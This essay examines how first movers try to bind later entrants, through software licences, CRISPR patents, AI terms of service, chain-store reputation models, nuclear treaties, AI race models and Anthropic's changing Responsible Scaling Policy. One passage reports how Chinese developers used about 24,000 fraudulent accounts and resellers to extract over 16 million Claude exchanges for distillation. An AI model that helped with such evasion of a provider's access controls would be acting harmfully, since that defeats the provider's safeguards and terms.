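Copyright lets a first mover set terms for people it has never dealt with. Distributing a program, modified or not, generally requires the copyright holder's permission, and the holder can attach conditions to that permission. Richard Stallman, an American programmer who wanted software to stay open, used this power in the GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989. The GPL lets anyone run, change and redistribute a program, but whoever distributes it, or a new program based on it, must make the source code available and pass on the same licence.

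Under the GPL, each recipient gets permission directly from the original copyright holders, so the terms still apply after the code has changed hands many times. An entrant can reject the licence, but then has no right to distribute the code. The licence therefore binds an entrant for as long as replacing the code would cost more than complying.

Copyright holders have to enforce the licence themselves. In 2004 Harald Welte, a Linux developer, obtained an injunction from a Munich court against Sitecom, which was distributing his code in its network equipment without meeting the licence's terms. Stallman's Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in 2008 and settled the next year, after Cisco agreed to appoint someone to oversee compliance. In 2010 a federal court in New York ordered Westinghouse Digital Electronics to pay $90,000 over televisions containing BusyBox, a set of small GPL programs,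 and to stop distributing them.

Suing is harder when a program has thousands of authors. Christoph Hellwig, another Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg and lost in 2016 because he had not adequately identified which parts of the disputed code were his.

The usual way to avoid the GPL is to write a new program that does the same job, because copyright protects code but not the ideas behind it. When the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, adopted a stricter version of the GPL in 2007, Apple stopped taking their updates and backed Clang, a new compiler with a permissive licence. AI has made rewriting much easier. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how text is encoded, released a version rewritten with Anthropic's Claude. He replaced its licence, a less strict variant of the GPL, with a permissive one. The library's original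 author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent.

An entrant can also keep its modified program on its own servers and sell access to it, because the ordinary GPL applies only to those who distribute copies. Moving abroad is less useful because copyright treaties cover almost every country, though someone still has to sue there to enforce the licence. Waiting for the copyright to expire is impractical because software can be protected for 95 years.

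### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

Patents give a first mover more power than copyright in one respect, because they also cover people who invent the same thing independently. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. It has used them to restrict what licensees may do.

When the Broad Institute licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited gene drives, which make almost all of an organism's offspring inherit a chosen gene. Scientific American reported that a gene drive could spread a new gene through a whole population within a few generations. The institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* also rules out using the technology to make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. According to the institute's *Principles for disseminating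 scientific innovations*, its biomedical licences do not permit human germline editing, which makes changes that children can inherit.

According to Corporate Knights' *New genes*, the Broad Institute planned to put the agricultural restrictions into any future agreements. The institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes one important case, a later joint licence with Pioneer, another seed company that controlled CRISPR patents. That licence includes the same prohibitions, so anyone who takes it is bound by them. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The Rise of the Ethical License*, saw such terms as a way to hold back controversial uses while society debates them.

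The institute has to enforce the terms itself, by ending a licence or suing for infringement. There is no well-known case of it doing either over these restrictions, so the main evidence that the restrictions work is that companies accepted them. This is weak evidence, because the companies may have given up little by accepting. Monsanto, for instance, had already promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds.

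The restrictions have less effect on people who don't need a commercial licence. Academic and non-profit laboratories do much of the research on gene drives, and the Broad and Pioneer let these laboratories use their patents for free. As a separate remedy, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist who helped develop gene drives, proposed enforcing gene-drive patents against academics who do not disclose their research plans.

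Patents also apply only where they are granted. The European Patent Office revoked one of the Broad's main CRISPR patents in 2018 and confirmed the decision in 2020. In China, the scientist He Jiankui used CRISPR to edit human embryos despite the Broad's ban on germline editing, and announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court jailed him in 2019 for practising medicine illegally.

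An entrant may be able to license from a different patent owner or use a different tool. The University of California, Berkeley and the University of Vienna have long disputed the Broad's claim to CRISPR-Cas9, and in May 2025 a US appeals court sent part of the dispute back to the patent office. An entrant that needs permission from only one side can choose the side with looser terms, but if it needs permission from both, either can block a use. An entrant can also edit genes with older methods or with enzymes that the patents do not cover. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so the Broad's earliest CRISPR-Cas9 patents will expire around 2033.

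### Terms against training rivals on a model's outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have tried to constrain later AI developers through their terms of service, which restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The main practice at issue is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train a model called Alpaca.

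These terms are weaker than the GPL because they depend mainly on contract. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025, so a developer will usually have no copyright in answers that its model wrote alone. Somebody who finds those answers on a public website may never have agreed to the terms. Vicuna, another 2023 model, was trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The terms have little legal hold over outsiders, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that join it.

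In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. By then anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and OpenAI's terms offered no practical way to withdraw them.

Anthropic gave a more detailed account in February 2026. It said DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and the companies got around this by using resellers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

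If Anthropic's account is right, its terms did not deter these companies. The terms gave Anthropic grounds to close accounts, but it had to find them first. It responded with better detection, stricter identity checks, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI had already begun hiding its models' raw reasoning in 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Such measures make distillation harder, but the first mover has to keep updating them as entrants find ways around them. An entrant can also avoid the dispute by distilling from a model whose owner permits it, as DeepSeek allows with R1.

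## The view that a leader binds entrants only while it can punish or pay them

Many strategists think that most first movers can bind later entrants only while they are able and willing to punish entrants that break their rules or reward those that comply. Anthropic's terms of service, for example, worked only to the extent that the company could find and close accounts that violated them. A leader has to give something up to punish or reward entrants, so its threats and promises may not be credible.

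### Selten's twenty towns

Reinhard Selten, the economist who introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium, posed a puzzle in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974; journal publication 1978) about a leader that faces many entrants in turn. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local entrant decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing everything that has happened so far. If it enters, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) gives the payoffs for each town.

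| What happens in the town | Store earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Entrant comes in and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

A price war costs the store 2, but the store earns an extra 3 for each later entrant the war deters, so fighting the first few entrants looks clearly worthwhile.

But in the twentieth town the store has no later entrants to deter, so it will share, and the last entrant will come in whatever has happened before. In the nineteenth town, a fight cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every entrant comes in, the store never fights, and it earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would earn if everyone stayed out.

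Selten called this a paradox because he found the logic sound but did not expect people to follow it. Trockel asks what the eighth entrant should do if the first seven trusted the logic, entered, and each faced a price war. If the eighth to sixteenth entrants all stay out, the store earns 45 from those nine towns, more than it could earn by sharing all 20. The fights would then have been worthwhile for the store, and the eighth entrant would have been right to take them seriously.

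### A small chance that the leader likes to fight

Two pairs of economists resolved the paradox in the same issue of a journal in 1982. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that entrants believe the store is probably an ordinary one with the payoffs above, but see a small chance that it is a tough one that prefers fighting to sharing. An ordinary store can then gain by imitating a tough one, because sharing even one market would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later entrant would come in.

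Suppose entrants think there is a 10 percent chance that the store is tough. An entrant gains 1 if the store shares and loses 1 if it fights, so it stays out when it thinks a fight is more likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 17 entrants stay out. The eighteenth enters, and an ordinary store fights it with probability one third. The overall chance of a fight is 40 percent: 10 percent from a tough store plus a third of the remaining 90.

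After a fight, the next entrant's estimate of the chance that the store is tough rises to 25 percent (10 divided by 40). At that estimate, the entrant expects to do equally well by entering or staying out, and it stays out two thirds of the time. This gives an ordinary store an expected gain of 2, which exactly covers its loss from the price war.

Applying Kreps and Wilson's formulas to Selten's payoffs shows how little doubt is needed.

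| Chance that the store is tough | Entrants certain to stay out, of 20 | Ordinary store's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 91 |

The store doesn't have to fight anybody to get these results. The early entrants stay out because they expect a fight, and since nobody tests the store, its reputation doesn't change.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different model, in which entrants suspect that the leader may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the frequency of price wars, but the threat of them can still deter entrants. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that established shipping lines used against newcomers in the early twentieth century,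 though they concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines also meant to scare off later entrants.

Reputation is worth more to a leader that expects more entrants. With only nine towns and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain store is tough, the first entrant would come in. This is a problem for leaders in technologies that only a few states or companies could ever develop. Such entrants may also have reputations of their own to defend. Kreps and Wilson studied a single entrant that gets repeated chances to enter and might itself be tough. They found that the two sides may fight for a long time, each hoping the other will give up first.

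### What a patient leader can count on

Kreps and Wilson's result depends on what kind of unusual leader entrants have in mind. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a more general result for a long-lived leader that faces an endless series of short-lived opponents. If there is any chance that the leader always takes the action it would most like to commit to, it earns at least a minimum payoff in every Nash equilibrium. As the leader becomes more patient, this minimum approaches what a real commitment would earn it.

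Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), give a short proof that also works for the chain store. Suppose entrants initially put the chance that the store is tough at 1 in 1,000, and an ordinary store decides to fight every entrant. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so each time a fight follows, entrants' estimate of the chance that the store is tough must at least double. After nine fights it is at least 51 percent, and nobody else comes in. The store therefore fights at most nine times, however long the game lasts, and earns 5 in each of the remaining towns.

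How much this is worth depends on how patient the store is. If it values profit in the next town at 99 percent of profit in this one, it can count on an average of about 4.57 per town. At 90 percent, it can count on only 1.94, less than the 2 it could get by always sharing.

The guarantee can disappear when the leader faces the same rival repeatedly. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived rival may suspect that the leader will behave well only until the rival gives in, and then turn on it. The leader's record cannot disprove this, because the rival has never yet given in. Two governments in an arms race are in roughly this position.

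Reputations also wear out when entrants see the leader's conduct imperfectly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003; journal version 2004) gives an example that we can read as a leader who either keeps its terms or cheats. When entrants trust it, the leader earns 2 by keeping its terms and 3 by cheating. When they don't, it earns 1 by cheating. Suppose entrants see only a sign of what it did, which is good 90 percent of the time when it keeps its terms and 10 percent of the time when it cheats. If everyone knows that the leader isn't committed to keeping its terms, it can average at most 1.875, however patient it is. If entrants believe there is a small chance that it always keeps them, a patient leader is guaranteed an average close to 2, measured from the start of the game.

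This advantage doesn't last forever. After a long good record, one bad sign hardly changes anyone's opinion, so the leader gains by cheating occasionally. Over time the bad signs accumulate, and entrants become almost certain that the leader is ordinary. If entrants could see every act, a single lapse would reveal this, and fear of that could keep the leader honest indefinitely. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) finds that reputation can also fail when outside news about the leader's type arrives in every period. The leader then has less reason to build a reputation, and some entrants may enter however long the game lasts and however patient the leader is.

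In all these models, the leader carries on after an entrant gets in. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) models a leader that a successful entrant can drive out for good. Even a very patient leader whose every act is visible may then gain nothing from a reputation, because it may not survive long enough to benefit. Luo finds that the leader can still earn as much as a committed leader if survival is likely enough to make the commitment worth keeping and if entrants act only on their current opinion of the leader. The first condition is hard to meet in a race where the first successful entrant takes away the leader's power to punish.

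### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of its scientists and officials expected the monopoly to be short. In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied efforts between 1944 and 1951 to control the new weapons. They found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people see a technology as a threat to human existence.

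In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented the radical American scheme to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, beginning with uranium mines, and inspect and license the rest. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators.

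The sequence mattered as much as the terms. Other countries would have to accept inspection and international control first, and the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its know-how only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls separately. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, since most members of the Security Council were friendly to the United States. In December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council.

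Both plans required one side to give up its leverage first, in return for a promise that was not credible. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and would then have had to trust them to disarm. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs and then had to trust the Soviet Union to accept inspectors.

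Perhaps no sequence would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and may never have meant to stop it.

The United States tried secrecy instead. In August 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information so tightly that it shut out even Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the design, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one. During its four-year monopoly on the bomb, the United States could have threatened war to stop the Soviet programme, but carrying out the threat would have meant starting another war in Europe soon after the last one. The threat became even less believable once the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

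### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries might follow within a decade. By then the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they drafted a treaty to do it.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe how countries without nuclear weapons changed the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed on a treaty that banned the spread of weapons technology. Countries without weapons objected that it would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots and give them nothing in return. Some of the objectors were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers needed them to join. The final text, which opened for signature in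 1968 and took effect in 1970, promised countries without weapons access to civilian nuclear technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian programme. A member can leave on three months' notice.

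India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. As of 2026, nearly every country belongs to the treaty and nine countries have nuclear weapons, although Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 could build them.

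It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on an American promise to defend them. Dane Swango, a historian whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the treaty was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping every country that signed and helped some that didn't. The trade may also have helped some countries get closer to a bomb. Several studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

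After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, most of the major suppliers began to insist that customers join non-proliferation agreements. According to research that Stafford and Trager cite, the prospect of technology then persuaded some countries to join the treaty. In 2008, however, the suppliers exempted India from their restrictions, although it had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. They accommodated India as Selten's store accommodates a rival when it decides to share a town, and other governments could see that a large enough entrant might eventually be let in.

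Punishment has had mixed results too. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks did heavy damage, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. The leaders' side of the bargain has also weakened, as New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

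### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager built a formal model of this kind of bargain and applied it to a race between two states for a transformative form of AI. One state starts ahead. In each period, a state that does research loses 1 unit of payoff and may make a discovery, and any discovery may win the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. Whichever state is ahead can give the other some of its older discoveries.

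Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an old one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, both race from then on.

In one of their examples, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one discovery in ten wins the race. A leader working alone would therefore take 25 periods on average to win. Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Winning the race is worth 1 in every later period, and losing it is worth −4.

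| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Would the laggard hold back? | Would the leader share? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The deal holds |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

The deal holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind, because the leader still worries about being overtaken and the laggard is willing to settle. When the laggard is one behind, it has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. When it is three behind, it would gladly accept free technology, but the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries.

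Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the deal fails at every distance, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. If the benefits of ordinary discoveries are small enough, a distant laggard drops out without being offered a share, and if they are large enough, neither side will hold back at any distance.

The leader could offer money instead, but Stafford and Trager found that this can fail where sharing technology works. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, the leader pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume the race shortly before then. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier, and the arrangement unravels from the end, as the threats do in Selten's towns. A single large payment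 is no better, since the laggard can take it and keep racing. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. Regular payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard then expects to be paid for a long time.

The negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit this pattern fairly well. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most countries accepted because they were not close enough to prefer building one. But the treaty had already divided the winners from everyone else. In the AI version, the laggard agrees to let its rival win the race, although losing lowers its payoff by 4 in every later period. That may be its best choice in the model, where the loss is fixed and known, but a government that feared conquest might refuse however far behind it was. The model also has only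 two states, so it does not show what happens when a third state can use the shared technology to catch up with both.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The leader can be the target of punishment as well as its source. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it produce a system powerful enough to dominate them. A state might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every major power could do this, none could expect to win by racing ahead. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual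 assured destruction, and argued that it already described relations between the AI powers.

If they are right, a first mover in AI can't dictate terms to its rivals, because it needs their tolerance to finish what it is building. The threat of sabotage is also more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage would prevent the harm the rival fears, while a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by striking back. In this respect, sabotage is more like the threats Schelling described that need no separate commitment.

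The main objection is that nobody would know when to carry out the threat. A missile launch is visible, but AI systems improve gradually, and a training run that will produce a decisive system may look much like one that won't. The leader can also hide its progress or spread its work over many sites.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader built a decisive system, and would lose an expected 30 to retaliation if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, the rival should attempt it once it thinks the project's chance of success is above 30 percent. If sabotage would only halve that chance, the threshold rises to 60 percent. A leader that can keep its rival's estimate below the threshold can finish the system without being sabotaged.

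Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested remedies including clearer warnings about which acts would provoke sabotage, more openness about AI projects, and building data centres far from cities so that attacks on them would kill fewer people. Remote data centres would probably also reduce the attacker's expected loss from sabotage. If that loss fell from 30 to 10, and sabotage was certain to work, the rival would strike once it saw a 10 percent chance that a project would produce a decisive system. The threat would be easier to believe, but up to nine in ten of the projects attacked at that threshold would never have produced such a system.

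## The view that a first mover's restraint binds only itself

A leader that cannot punish or pay its rivals can still limit its own conduct and hope that others will accept the same limit. Sceptics reply that an entrant who gains from the leader's restraint has no reason to copy it.

In the original duopoly, if both firms held their output to 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18 instead of the usual 16. But if the first firm commits to 3, the entrant would earn 18 by matching it and 20.25 by producing 4.5, its best reply. The first firm would then earn only 13.5. Total output would fall only from 8 to 7.5, because the entrant would replace half of what the first firm gave up.

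Restraint works better when a firm's best response to a rival holding back is to hold back too. In the price game described earlier, when the leader raised its price from 4 to 6, the entrant raised its own from 4 to 5. But the entrant raised its price only half as much as the leader and earned more. An AI race could resemble either game, and AI companies have provided some evidence about which since 2023.

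### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, such as requiring stricter safeguards if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

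Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if its competitors carried on. (The promise was never quite absolute. From October 2024 the policy let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a less careful rival reached the same capabilities first.)

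Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

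This argument has some force against the sceptics because it gives rivals a selfish reason to copy the leader. But the strength of that reason depends on how much the recruits and customers at stake are worth. Suppose a company loses recruits worth 3 units because it lacks some practice. It will adopt the practice if doing so costs 1 unit, but not if the practice is a pause in development that costs 50.

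### What rivals and governments copied

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Some companies also built filters like those Anthropic developed for ASL-3, which block help with biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set.

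Governments then began to write the practice into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements. In the European Union, a code of practice published in July 2025 calls for a written safety framework and gives developers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Anthropic (2026) counts all three as successes for its policy, saying that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform them.

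These laws do bind later entrants, but through the state's power to punish, and they cover only the parts of the policy that legislators adopted. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for a company's models. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes and justifies any major change within 30 days.

It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was promoting responsible scaling policies to the whole industry at about the same time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have published safety frameworks anyway. Anthropic's example may have influenced the format of those frameworks more than the decision to publish them.

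### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to stopping unilaterally if safeguards are inadequate, although an appendix contains some commitments that depend on what competitors do. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

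One of Anthropic's reasons was that it could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade rivals and governments to act on evidence that left Anthropic itself unsure.

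Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. It added that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that its future models could need. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, which found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily would have undermined the policy's purpose.

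Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change. He had promoted such policies since 2023. He said he had always regarded the original policy as a first version, and that an entirely new kind of risk management was bound to change dramatically. In his view, voluntary commitments were mainly a route to regulation, and the political will for regulation had fallen far short of his hopes. In 2024 he had suggested that companies include escape clauses in case a less careful rival caught up.

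Critics answered that Anthropic had presented the policy very differently at the time. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it would bind the company even if the company later wanted to abandon it. Others said that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. The critics mainly argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the conditions whenever it likes. On this view, whether Anthropic would pause had always depended on whether its leaders wanted to.

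The policy's history gives the critics some support. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model. Still, the policy had some effect. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply.

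Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Version 3.1, from April, makes explicit that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks it should. This leaves all of Anthropic's options open, so it is the opposite of a commitment. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the latest. It is the ninth version in less than three years.

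### Binding or merely cheap?

The parts of Anthropic's policy that other companies adopted most widely were the cheapest. Writing and publishing a framework costs a large AI company very little. Filters against biological misuse cost more, and only some companies adopted them. Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable.

The promise to stop also spread, at least on paper, since the companies at Seoul made a version of it. But such a promise doesn't constrain a company until a model becomes too dangerous to continue with, and by February 2026 no company had publicly stopped training a model because its framework required it. Anthropic withdrew its own promise before ever having to act on it.

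The spread of frameworks is weak evidence that Anthropic bound anyone. Better evidence would be a rival giving up something valuable because Anthropic had done so first, but there is no well-known example. This history doesn't give the sceptics much support either, because Anthropic never paused under the policy and so its rivals had no pause to copy.

### What happens if one lab slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how rivals would respond, since there is no real example to study. In the model, three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts in every field. Slower research gives the labs more time to learn how to make AI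 safe. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the value of all three.

In this example, each surviving lab's business is worth 100, and one lab also wins a prize worth 300. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by about 1.08.

A month's delay reduces a racing lab's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent from waiting and another 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning. The delay reduces only the lab's own third of the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger. The lab will therefore accept it only if the same delay by all three labs would reduce the hazard by at least about 0.083, three times the lab's own loss. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds unchanged, so they would gain from it as long as each month of delay reduced the hazard by more than 0.0025.

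In Gan's baseline, racing labs spend half of their computing power on this research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The common rule that is best for the labs cuts that share to 0.06 percent, which lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

If only one lab slows to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring, and most of it comes from the restrained lab. Under Gan's assumptions, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted, so their response contributes only about 4 of the 18 points.

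Gan's payoff formula also shows who gains from the restraint.

| | Chance of catastrophe | First lab's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 48 | 48 |
| Only the first lab slows | 57% | 38 | 101 |
| All three slow | 6% | 158 | 158 |

The restrained lab loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, because its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its rivals' expected payoffs more than double, because they are more likely to survive and have one fewer serious competitor. All three labs would do much better if everyone slowed, but each would then gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

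Milder restraint has similarly modest effects. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. A rule holding all three labs to 10 percent would lower the chance to 52 percent.

The rivals slow at all because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from extra speed. But Gan shows that when three equally fast labs are racing and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's business. If it is worth less, they speed up. The baseline uses a ratio of exactly three, at which a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times a lab's business for the others to slow, so restraint spreads less easily among more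 labs.

The figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed the 50 percent research share and chose the strength of the contest to fit that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it by only 21 percentage points. In the model, each lab also picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't hold back for a few months to see whether others follow.

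The model also leaves out recruits, customers and reputation, which Amodei relies on to start a race to the top. It therefore shows how weak a first mover's example is when none of these matter, but not how much they would help.

### The White House accord and a six-week delay

On 29 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. Like the published frameworks, it gives rivals a common way to check for danger but doesn't require them to slow development.

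Gan's model suggests that safety measures alone would achieve less than they appear to. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also race harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4 percent. The model doesn't measure how well audits work.

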